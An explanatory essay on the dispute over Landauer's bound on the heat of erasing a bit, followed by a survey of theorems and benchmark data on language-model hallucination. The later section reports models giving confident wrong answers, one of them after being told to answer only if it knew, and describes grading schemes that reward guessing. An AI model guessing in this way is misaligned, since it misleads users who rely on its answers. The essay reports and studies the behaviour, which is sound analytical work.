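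### Earman and Norton's dilemma

In Bennett's account, Maxwell's demon fails because erasing its memory creates entropy. In 1998 and 1999 Norton and John Earman asked why anyone should believe that erasure creates enough entropy to defeat the demon. If the reason is that the second law of thermodynamics requires it, the account has assumed from the start that the demon fails. Otherwise, its supporters have to state the new physical principle and give independent evidence for it. Norton (2005), in *Eaters of the lotus*, adds that a derivation can assume the demon's failure without mentioning the second law, by assuming that everything involved follows the normal statistics of thermal equilibrium.

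Bennett accepted the first option in his 2003 reply. He agreed that Landauer's principle is in a sense a "straightforward consequence or restatement of the Second Law", and called this the objection with the most merit. He defended the principle as a way to teach students where the demon must dissipate energy and to steer them away from the old belief that every step must do so.

This was a real concession, since it means the principle cannot be used to defend the second law against Maxwell's demon. But it doesn't weaken the bound itself. If the second law implies the bound, the bound is as trustworthy as the second law, provided the other premises hold. An engineer who wants to know how little heat a chip could release doesn't need a principle independent of the second law.

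The concession matters more to anyone who wants to explain why a demon fails. In 1912 Marian Smoluchowski described a demon that is a one-way valve between two gases. The flap has to be light enough for a single molecule to push it open, but a flap that light has enough thermal motion to swing open at random and let molecules back through. The valve has no memory to erase, so, as Norton (2013) points out in *All Shook Up*, erasure cannot be why it fails.

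Norton offers a more general reason. The microscopic states in which a gas looks evenly spread fill almost all of its phase space, the space of every possible arrangement and motion of its molecules. A working demon would have to take nearly all of those states into the tiny remainder, where one side is hot and the other cold, and then return to its starting state. The laws of mechanics preserve volume in phase space, so the states don't fit into the remainder, much as eight files can't each be compressed to a different one of seven shorter files. This argument assumes neither the second law nor anything about information.

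### Not knowing a bit is not thermal disorder

Norton mainly objects that the early proofs confuse ignorance with disorder. Suppose a memory consists of one molecule in a box with a partition, where left means 0 and right means 1. In Landauer's argument, the memory has twice as many possible states before the reset as after it. Norton replies that the molecule stays in one half before the reset and cannot reach the other. If it could, the box would be useless as a memory. The molecule therefore has the same amount of room before and after the reset, which only changes which half it is in.

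Norton thinks the heat comes from the procedure used to erase the box. The standard procedure is to remove the partition, let the molecule move through both halves, and then push it into the left half with a piston. Removing the partition creates k ln 2 of entropy, and the compression passes it to the surroundings as heat. In 2013 Norton called removing the partition "ill-advised" and said nobody had shown it to be necessary.

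He is right that uncertainty does not produce heat by itself. He observes that the formula behind the early proofs would also assign k ln 2 of entropy to a person who thinks there is an even chance that an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs.

In *Landauer Defended* (2013), James Ladyman and Katie Robertson, philosophers then at the University of Bristol, argue that not knowing which side the molecule is on still limits what anyone can do with the box. They imagine 100 boxes. If every molecule is on the left, one routine extracts work from all of them. If each could be on either side, the same routine puts the piston on the wrong side about half the time and uses up work instead. This example illustrates the premise that the later proofs rely on, that an eraser has to follow one procedure that works for both values, but it doesn't prove the bound.

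### A proof that covers every eraser

Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005), in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*, used that premise in a new proof, which appeared in a journal in 2007. They openly assume the second law. Instead of examining how an eraser works, they attach an arbitrary one to a version of Szilard's engine. In the simplest case, the memory's two states have equal entropy and the cycle runs as follows:

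1. Slide a partition into the middle of a box that holds one molecule.
2. Set the memory to 0 if the molecule is on the left and to 1 if it is on the right.
3. Use the memory to choose where the piston goes, and let the molecule push it back. This takes kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings and turns it into work.
4. Run the eraser, which returns the memory to 0.

The box and the memory are now as they were at the start. If the eraser released less than kT ln 2 on average, repeating the cycle would keep turning heat into work, which the second law forbids. Unlike Brillouin's calculation, this argument covers every method.

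The proof also limits the two values separately. Let a and b be the increases in total entropy, in units of k, when the eraser starts with a 0 and with a 1. Then

e^(−a) + e^(−b) ≤ 1

If the two are equal, each is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A designer can reduce the value for erasing a 0 to 0.1, but the value for erasing a 1 is then at least 2.35. The inequality contains no probability that the bit is 0 or 1, so it doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the data. The even odds in the cycle come from a molecule's thermal motion, which is physically real.

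Steps 2 and 3 of the proof assume that a device can detect a molecule's position and act on it without releasing heat. Norton (2011) replied in *Waiting for Landauer* that, on the same assumption, a device could also erase the memory without releasing heat. His eraser checks the memory and, if it finds a 1, slides the molecule across to 0. With this eraser in step 4, the cycle breaks the second law. A second design checks the memory and, if it finds a 1, lifts the partition and puts it back, repeating this until it finds a 0. Ten repetitions succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Norton doesn't believe that either eraser would work. He means to show that the proof's premises contradict one another and so can't establish the bound.

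Ladyman and Robertson answered that Norton's eraser uses an operation the original proof did not include. In the original cycle, one object always controls a different one and keeps its own value, whereas in Norton's eraser a bit controls its own reset, leaving no record of its earlier value. Norton had suggested that a robot could perform the reset by moving the molecule when triggered and then returning to its ready state. Ladyman and Robertson say that the robot must carry a record of the bit while it acts, so returning to the ready state is itself an erasure. If the robot keeps the record, it has only reset a bit of which a copy survives, and both sides agree that this need not increase total entropy. Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, called the point about control irrelevant, arguing that his process only combines steps that the proof already allows.

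Ladyman and Robertson have the better of this exchange, and an argument in Norton's own later work helps to show why. Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, considers an eraser that follows the same physical laws, with the same schedule of forces, whichever value it starts from. Let V₀ be the volume of phase space that the memory and its surroundings can occupy when the bit is 0, and V₁ the volume when it is 1. Mechanics preserves volume, so the final region must be at least as large as V₀ + V₁. If we treat that region as a single state, the entropy has risen by at least

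k ln((V₀ + V₁)/V₀) for a 0, and k ln((V₀ + V₁)/V₁) for a 1

With equal volumes, both are k ln 2. In general, when a and b take these minimum values, e^(−a) + e^(−b) equals 1, the limit that Short and colleagues found. This limit applies to the robot too, because the volume includes its own states. Norton now writes that "erasure is essentially thermalization", so the step he once called ill-advised is unavoidable for an eraser of this kind.

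Norton still rejects the connection with information. If nine bits in ten are 0, Shannon's formula gives an average minimum of 0.33k of entropy, but erasing a memory with two equal halves by this method creates 0.69k whatever the odds. He concludes that the formula gives the right amount only when the odds match the volumes. That is correct, but Landauer's principle sets a minimum of 0.33k, which a device that creates 0.69k doesn't violate. A box with its partition nine-tenths of the way along, where the larger part stands for 0, would create only that minimum. The rest of this part of the dispute is mostly about whether "information" is a helpful name for the quantity.

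### Norton's own impossibility result

Another of Norton's objections would make the bound on erasure almost irrelevant if its broadest reading were correct. The cycle in the 2007 proof needs a piston that one molecule can push without waste, so the piston must be light enough for the molecule's weak pressure to balance its weight. Norton calculates that thermal motion would scatter the height of such a piston by about kT/Mg, where M is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which is also the height at which it is supposed to rest. The piston would therefore wander all over the cylinder instead of rising smoothly.

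He generalises this into what he calls a no-go result. Norton (2019), in *A Hot Mess*, derives it from Boltzmann's formula, which says that a state's entropy is k times the logarithm of its probability. A perfectly reversible process creates no entropy, so its beginning and end are equally probable, and thermal fluctuations are as likely to leave it at one as at the other. To make the process finish, the designer has to create entropy:

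ΔS = k ln(P_end / P_start)

For odds of 20 to 1 in favour of completion, the entropy is k ln 20, or about 3k. That is more than four times the k ln 2 of Landauer's principle, and it applies to both reversible and irreversible steps. Cooling the machine reduces the heat but not the entropy.

Odds of 20 to 1 would be hopeless for a computer, since about one step in 21 would fail. Norton also gives a figure of 25k, which raises the odds to about 7 × 10^10 to 1. A program of a billion steps would then have about a 1.4 per cent chance of going wrong somewhere, but every step would create 36 times as much entropy as Landauer's minimum.

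Norton says this vindicates the old belief that each act of information processing dissipates around kT of energy. If so, Landauer and Bennett were too quick to reject that belief, and the textbook account, in which a true bound replaced a false one, needs correcting. But the no-go result is itself an impossibility argument, so its premises need the same scrutiny.

*Going Round in Circles* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2014) makes two objections to Norton's argument. The first is that something drives the processes in a computer, so they don't depend on fluctuations to move them forward. This is the better objection, but Norton can answer that whatever drives them is a physical system with fluctuations of its own. The second is that the argument never uses the fact that the system is small, so it would also rule out perfectly reversible steam engines. This objection is weak, because no engine is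 perfectly reversible and 25k is far too small to notice in one. Ladyman and Robertson conclude only that Norton has not established his result. They allow that fluctuations may prevent reversible processes at the molecular scale, and they do not dismiss his worry about proofs that ignore fluctuations.

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold took up that worry in *Shakin’ All Over* (2020), which proves the erasure bound from statistical mechanics without assuming the second law or that any process is reversible. Myrvold also argues that fluctuations don't prevent a process from coming arbitrarily close to reversibility. They make the heat vary widely from run to run, but the bound applies to the average, and the average waste shrinks as the operator changes the forces more slowly.

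Myrvold and Norton (2023) explained jointly, in *On Norton’s “…Shook…” and Myrvold’s “Shakin’ …”*, that Myrvold's result is compatible with Norton's no-go result, though it had looked like a refutation. Myrvold's calculation covers the memory and the heat bath, and takes the changing forces as given. Norton also counts the entropy created by the machinery that changes the forces. The erasure bound therefore limits one part of the machine, while the no-go result is meant to apply to all of it.

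Norton's result also implies less than his rhetoric suggests. The entropy a step must create rises with the reliability required, so there is no fixed minimum per step. For 2 to 1 odds of success, the minimum is exactly k ln 2, and for even odds it is zero.

More importantly, the formula applies to each stage that must finish before the next begins, and a designer can choose how many of those there are. Bennett's "Brownian computer", which is driven by thermal motion, has no such stages, only an energy trap at the end of the whole program. By Norton's formulas, letting a system wander over n stages creates k ln n of entropy. For a billion stages that is about 21k, and a trap deep enough to give odds of 20 to 1 brings the total to about 24k. Completing the same billion steps one at a time, at 20 to 1 each, would create 3 billion k. Norton insists that Bennett was wrong to call this computer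 thermodynamically reversible, since its wandering is like a gas expanding into a vacuum. But he accepts that such a design might reduce a long computation to a single step, although he says nobody has achieved this. The computer would also be slow, because a random walk needs roughly 10^18 moves to cross a billion stages.

The formula doesn't limit how much one step can do, either. If one stroke of a shared clock moved a million gates together, and they followed it faithfully, 3k would be enough for the whole stroke. We can't determine from Boltzmann's formula whether real gates could follow the clock that closely, because that depends on the circuits.

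Norton has shown that any machine must create entropy to complete molecular-scale steps reliably, and that many authors left this out. The title of one of his papers, *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, would be justified only by a stronger result, such as that every logical operation must create 3k of entropy, and he has not shown that.

### Measuring the heat of one bit

Antoine Bérut and colleagues reported a test of Landauer's principle in *Nature* in 2012. Their one-bit memory was a glass bead, two micrometres wide, in water. A laser held it in either of two neighbouring spots, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters weakened the barrier between the spots, pushed the bead towards one of them by moving the water around it, and restored the barrier. They calculated the heat from recordings of the bead's motion. Fast erasures released much more heat than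 kT ln 2, but the average fell towards that value as the cycles grew longer.

In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer made a more precise test with a feedback trap. A camera followed a small particle while a computer adjusted electric forces to push it as if it were in one of two hollows. For very slow erasures, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, against a prediction of 0.69 kT. In a control, similar movements that did not reduce the number of possible states took almost no work. Two years later, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues reset tiny magnets, a kind of memory much closer to commercial storage, and measured an energy loss within two standard deviations of kT ln 2.

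Norton thought the 2012 experiment confirmed something nobody doubted. Lowering the barrier lets the bead wander between the two spots, and the push then confines it to half the space. Physicists already knew that compressing an ideal gas to half its volume releases kT ln 2 of heat per molecule. He also complained that the team had left out the entropy created by the motor and the lasers.

The first complaint is partly right. Reaching kT ln 2 with one procedure shows that the bound is close to attainable, but doesn't show that no other procedure could do better. Only a proof can cover all procedures. The experiments still add something to the proofs, because the control in the feedback trap shows that the energy required falls to nearly zero when the procedure doesn't merge two states into one, as we would expect from Landauer's principle.

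The complaint about the equipment is also right, and it limits how well the experiments can test Norton's own result. A ten-milliwatt laser running for 40 seconds delivers 0.4 joules, about 10^20 times kT ln 2, and an extra 3k of entropy would be too small to detect beside that. The experiments therefore support the bound on the memory and its surroundings but do not test the minimum for a whole machine. The superconducting memory bit of 2026 does not settle the matter either, because its estimated 3.5 kT per switch is above both Landauer's figure and Norton's figure for odds of 20 to 1.

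### Erasing a bit for less

Some erasures do release less than kT ln 2, but they break the bound only if they meet the premises of its proof. Myrvold's version assumes that all the heat goes to baths in ordinary thermal equilibrium, and that the memory starts with no relevant correlation with the baths or with any helper system. It also assumes that the whole arrangement obeys the laws of mechanics and that the helpers finish as they began. The familiar figure of kT ln 2 is an average that further assumes complete erasure, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a memory whose two states have the same entropy.

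| Case | Premise that fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| One run releases very little heat | The figure is an average | Other runs make up for it |
| The reset fails one time in 20 | Erasure is complete | A minimum of 0.49 kT |
| Nine bits in ten are 0 | The two values are equally likely | A minimum of 0.33 kT |
| A copy of the bit exists elsewhere | The bit is independent of everything else | Erasing the last copy costs the usual amount |
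| The state for 0 has more room than the state for 1 | The two states have equal entropy | Memory and surroundings together gain k ln 2 on average |
| The heat bath is out of equilibrium | The bath is ordinary | The cost of preparing the bath |

In 2016, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer demonstrated the case of unequal states using a feedback trap with one hollow roomier than the other, and erased bits with less than kT ln 2 of work on average. Resetting to the roomier state leaves the memory with more entropy within its state than it had on average before, so the surroundings need to take up less heat. If the state for 0 has four times as much room as the state for 1, and the two values are equally likely, the minimum heat for resetting to 0 is zero. Repeating the erasure requires writing fresh random data into the memory, which removes the extra entropy and offsets the saving.

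Changing the heat bath looks more like a real violation. In a letter to the journal Inference (2019), the physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan defend Landauer's principle against Norton but say that a "squeezed" thermal bath can violate it. Squeezing reduces the random motion in one variable and increases it in another, so an eraser can use the less random one. They add that preparing such a bath takes resources of its own. Similarly, a bath that a demon has biased in advance is no longer an ordinary bath, so the theorem doesn't apply to the erasure alone, and a fair account has to include whatever resources the demon used to bias it.

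None of these cases refutes the bound, but a defender could abuse this kind of reply. If every low reading were explained by some new hidden use of energy, the bound would be impossible to test. It can be tested here because the premises were explicit and the theory predicts how much energy each change should save. An erasure that met all the premises and still averaged well below kT ln 2 would be a serious problem for the bound and for the statistical mechanics behind it.

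### One case, chosen for its outcome

This history shows that able physicists can believe in a limit for years because of a premise that nobody examined. A bound can also be true even though its first proof failed, as Landauer's probably is. Experiments can agree with a bound without testing a wider version of it.

The dispute over computing and heat can't show how often impossibility claims fail. It is a useful precedent because its bounds changed, but choosing it for that reason makes failure look common. Perpetual motion machines would have suggested the opposite, since no inventor has managed to build one. Even in the dispute over computing and heat, the second law of thermodynamics survived, and nearly everyone involved relied on it or on the statistical mechanics that supports it.

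Historians might disagree about whether the second law itself held or had to be weakened. In 1904 Henri Poincaré remarked that the jiggling of pollen grains under a microscope seemed to show heat turning back into motion, contrary to the law as physicists then stated it. Physicists came to accept a statistical version, which Szilard compared to a casino where a gambler may win now and then but no system guarantees a profit.

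Failed bounds are also hard to count. The mistaken beliefs about measurement, communication and logic could count as three false bounds or as one mistake made three times. Since most of the early discussion was unpublished, nobody knows how many other limits people proposed and dropped. Norton would dispute that the old bound on every step failed, since he thinks it was roughly right for reasons its supporters only partly understood. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would need a list of impossibility claims chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a way to score cases on which experts still disagree.

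## Hallucination: what the theorems prove and what error rates show

Several theorists have published proofs that language models must hallucinate, each using a different formal definition of hallucination. A reader could mistake a true result about the formal term for proof that users will always see some false statements. Later authors made a similar mistake when they applied Shannon's theorem about transmission lines to all communication.

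### A truth chosen to differ from every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that returns a string of text for every input string. A "ground truth" function f gives each input exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

The proof is a relative of Turing's halting proof and has three steps:

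1. List the models in order, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry.
2. List all possible inputs in order.
3. Choose f so that its output on the first input differs from the first model's, its output on the second input differs from the second model's, and so on down the list.

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the construction might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
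|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Each correct answer is the reverse of the one in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to the i-th input that differs from the outputs of the first i models. The third model is then wrong on input 3 and every later input.

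This argument works only for a list of models that a program can generate. Such a list can include every model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, which according to Xu and colleagues covers all existing models. But f is then computable too, so some program outside the list gets every answer right. No program can list all the programs that always return an output, so for models in general Xu and colleagues prove only the weaker result that each model fails on some truth, which may differ between models.

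In this proof, the correct answers depend on the models, whereas Canberra is the capital of Australia whichever model we test. Xu and colleagues apply the theorem to real models by saying that their formal world is part of the real one. This argument is weak because the theorem shows that a model would fail if the correct answers followed a certain function, but not that the correct answers about capitals or drug doses follow such a function.

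They also list real tasks that are too hard for any model with a polynomial time limit, such as writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than 10^15 strings, so the model can't finish, but it can say so without telling the user anything false.

The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't use any fact about language. It applies equally to a spreadsheet or an autopilot, since each is a program and every program fails to compute some function. They conclude that language models must not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as human control. That may be good advice, but the theorem is a poor reason for it because it applies to autopilots too.

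### Whether "I don't know" counts

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless f happens to give it as the correct output. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues say that a model may decline any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They claim that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, it hallucinates "in some formal world".

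This is true, but a user learns very little from it. Suppose a model has never seen the sum 3,127 + 4,205 and answers 7,332. The answer is right, but in some formal world the correct output is something else, and in that world the model hallucinates.

Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem about models in general doesn't apply to a model that can consult a search engine or a database. They prove the theorem by fixing the model's answers and then choosing a truth that differs from them. If the model can look up the truth, its answers change when the truth does. The researchers call this kind of lookup a potentially effective remedy, but say nobody knows how well it scales to real tasks.

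### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the negative theorem, then argue that it has no practical importance. They allow an input to have several acceptable outputs and construct a single truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, because that program would be a model that never fails on it.

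Suzuki and colleagues then ask how often users would meet the failures. If inputs arrive with fixed probabilities, a model's hallucination probability is the chance that its output on the next input is unacceptable. They prove that one training method can make this probability as small as a developer likes, whatever the truth is. The method needs enough training examples, the inputs must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and every training answer must be acceptable. To know in advance how many examples are enough, the developer also needs some information about how long inputs tend to be.

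The negative and positive theorems are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose someone picks a whole number, choosing 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that fails on every number above 30 fails on infinitely many inputs, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a billion.

The training method in the proof is rote learning. The program stores every question in its training data, along with the answer, and returns a blank for any other question. There are only finitely many questions up to a given length, so with enough data the program will have stored nearly all the questions people ask.

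Suppose 99.5 per cent of questions have at most 20 characters, taken from 26 letters and a space. The paper's formula then requires about 2 × 10^34 examples to bring the hallucination probability below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such exponential growth in the data required without assuming something about the structure of language. Language has plenty of structure, so they don't suggest that real models need this much data.

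They offer the theorem only as a rebuttal. They argue that if a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithms, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain it. The rebuttal works, but it gives no reason to expect a low error rate from any particular model. It also assumes that nobody is searching for inputs that make the model fail.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a statistical argument to derive a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated base models. Base models are models that developers have trained to predict text but have not yet adjusted to be helpful or accurate. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Here, a base model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability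 appear in real text about that often.

The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday, but birthdays are simpler. Suppose the training data contain a billion true statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of these are about people whose birthday appears only once.

About 20 per cent of new statements should give birthdays that are missing from the data. If we removed one of the billion statements at random, there would be a one in five chance that it was the only statement about that person, in which case the remaining data wouldn't contain the birthday. A new statement is in much the same position as the removed one. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

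A calibrated model has to reproduce that proportion, so about 20 per cent of the birthdays it generates will be ones it has never seen. It has no means of telling which of 365 dates is right, and almost all of those birthdays will be false. In general, with high probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the bound to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know". With their formula, the corrections in the birthday example come to about one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 19 per cent of the time. With only a million statements, the corrections are larger and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs no more than about 20 per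 cent of the time, so the bound is nearly exact for large data sets.

The proof makes several simplifying assumptions, including that false claims of the relevant kind greatly outnumber true ones and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. The second assumption fails for a person who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and predict the next lunch correctly.

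The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to cite articles that don't exist, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination, because most real articles appear repeatedly, in authors' CVs and in several indexes. They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.

They also caution against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because a developer can give up calibration. After the first stage of training, developers normally do "post-training", partly to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI found that post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated on a multiple-choice test.

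Losing calibration matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities as a measure of confidence, but calibration in the theorem means how closely the model's claims match the frequencies in real text. A model that replies "I don't know" about every obscure birthday is poorly calibrated in this sense, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. It may still be excellent at judging which birthdays it would get right.

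### Judging a statement and producing one

Kalai and colleagues explain the bound by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose half the statements in a test are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from a set of plausible errors. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of errors. Any base model can act as a judge if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They prove that

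error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgements) − V/E − δ

where δ is the model's miscalibration at that threshold.

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error. In that case the model gives the error a probability above 1/E and so produces it at least that often. The judge can also reject valid statements. If these make up 10 per cent of real text, a calibrated model gives about 10 per cent of its probability to statements the judge rejects. The rejected valid statements have a probability of at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, so when errors vastly outnumber valid statements, nearly all of that 10 per cent goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

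Anything that makes statements hard to judge also makes a base model err. Sometimes the information is missing, as with an unrecorded birthday. In other cases the model is too limited, and the bound doesn't apply to a better one. For example, "trigram" models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word using only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. This is a valid impossibility theorem about trigram models, and engineers got around it by building models that use more of the preceding text.

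A more recent example is counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Language models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give an example of a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound doesn't apply to this system because it isn't calibrated. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models".

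Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the same system hallucinates almost constantly, because "I don't know" is hardly ever the one correct output. The apparent disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable is therefore largely about whether abstention, or declining to answer, counts as hallucination. Abstention may be unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead users as a false statement does, so Kalai and colleagues' definition is closer to what users care about.

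Abstaining is easy, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They attribute this guessing to the way the field grades models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

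They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and someone who guesses a birthday at random can expect to lose almost all of them.

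The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish that grading is the main reason models guess. Users may also prefer confident replies, and developers often train on users' preferences. Under either explanation, models would be guessing because of what developers reward, which developers can change. Giving the model a search engine would not be enough to stop the guessing, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing.

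### Four properties that no model can combine

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that abstention has a cost too, because every reply to a question that draws on several pieces of knowledge must sacrifice something. He compares the inside of a model to an auction in which its components, such as attention heads, bid to influence the reply. He proves that no such model can have all four of these properties:

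- **Truthfulness:** each component does best by representing its knowledge accurately.
- **Information conservation:** the components' "information contributions" add up to zero.
- **Knowledge revelation:** every component with relevant knowledge takes part.
- **Optimality:** the reply is as close to the truth as the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz's first proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which describes the only payment rules that make honest bidding the best strategy for everyone. In his proof, the payments represent information contributions. Under the rule he selects, no payment is ever negative and at least one is sometimes positive, so they can't always add up to zero as conservation requires.

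Users would probably want truthfulness, knowledge revelation and optimality, but conservation is harder to defend. Although Karpowicz introduces it as a safeguard against fabrication, it forbids much more. He shows that when the components' knowledge is independent, a reply that satisfies conservation contains no more information than the model could have given without their contributions. This means a component that supplied a true and relevant fact would break the rule.

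His second proof covers a model that averages its components' probabilities. Suppose one component gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, so the average is 0.7. Under logarithmic scoring, the average forecast gets ln 0.7, or about −0.36, while the two components' own scores average about −0.40. The gap of 0.04 violates conservation, and Karpowicz treats such gaps as a sign of unjustified confidence. But 0.7 is less confident than one of the two components and may be the right figure. A gap appears whenever the components disagree, even if the model answers correctly or says that it doesn't know.

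An example in the paper also shows that the sacrifice can be small. A user asks how some diplomatic talks ended, and the model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but none about the result. It could reply with exactly that. By Karpowicz's account, this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, but "may appear irritating and unsatisfying" beside a confident invention. Many users would accept that. He presents the theorem as a guide to trade-offs, so that a medical system might favour truthfulness and a writing tool might favour invention. That is sensible advice, but his title implies a stronger result. If a designer can give up conservation alone, the theorem doesn't show that anyone has to put up with false statements.

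### Catching hallucinations automatically

Another way to deal with false statements is to detect them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must determine whether a model can ever produce a false statement. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. It receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It gives a verdict after each new true statement, and succeeds if its verdicts eventually become correct and stay correct.

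A simple case shows why true examples may not be enough to detect hallucination. Suppose the statements are positive whole numbers, the true ones are either all the numbers or just those from 1 up to some limit, and the model can produce any number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. If 1 were the only true statement, the model would be hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually report hallucination. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector reports hallucination again, moves on to 3, and continues this way forever. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has reported hallucination infinitely often.

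Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations from true examples is possible exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from those examples. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that such identification is possible only for rather special collections of worlds. The paper's illustration, in which the true numbers are the multiples of some unknown number, is actually a solvable case, since the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the unknown number. This error doesn't affect the theorem.

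The obstacle disappears if experts also supply false statements and label them as false. The detector flags the model if it would produce any of these statements. If every statement eventually appears with its label, any falsehood the model can produce will be among them. This works for every list of possible worlds, but the theorem puts no limit on how much labelling the experts must do.

Such a detector's finding that a model hallucinates is final because it rests on a known falsehood, but the next labelled statement might overturn a finding that the model doesn't. Most users want to know whether the sentence in front of them is false, while the detector only assesses whether the model could ever produce a false one.

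Some methods address the users' question without labels. Karbasi and colleagues describe one called SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to the same question from a model and treats disagreement among them as a warning. It would probably have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave, but it can miss an error that the model repeats every time.

### What current models do when they lack the answer

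None of these theorems gives an error rate for the models people use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one with AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that lets models decline to answer. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

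The rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

| Model | Developer | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
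| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing each model's accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On one version of the firm's results page, the lowest rate was 1 per cent, from a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. Such a small model can't store many facts, so its rate was probably low because it often declined to answer.

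Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same page, at 67 per cent. The page also lists a net score for each model, from −100 to 100, which is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. Fable 5.1 scored 43. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24 per cent of all the questions. That is nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a higher rate than any in the table, so the most accurate model also guessed often.

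A model can combine wide knowledge with restraint, though. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on AA-Omniscience in October, with a hallucination rate of only 11 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest rate in the table, matched GPT-6 Astra on the firm's broader Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. AA-Omniscience is part of the Intelligence Index, so restraint raises the index score, but the other parts test different abilities.

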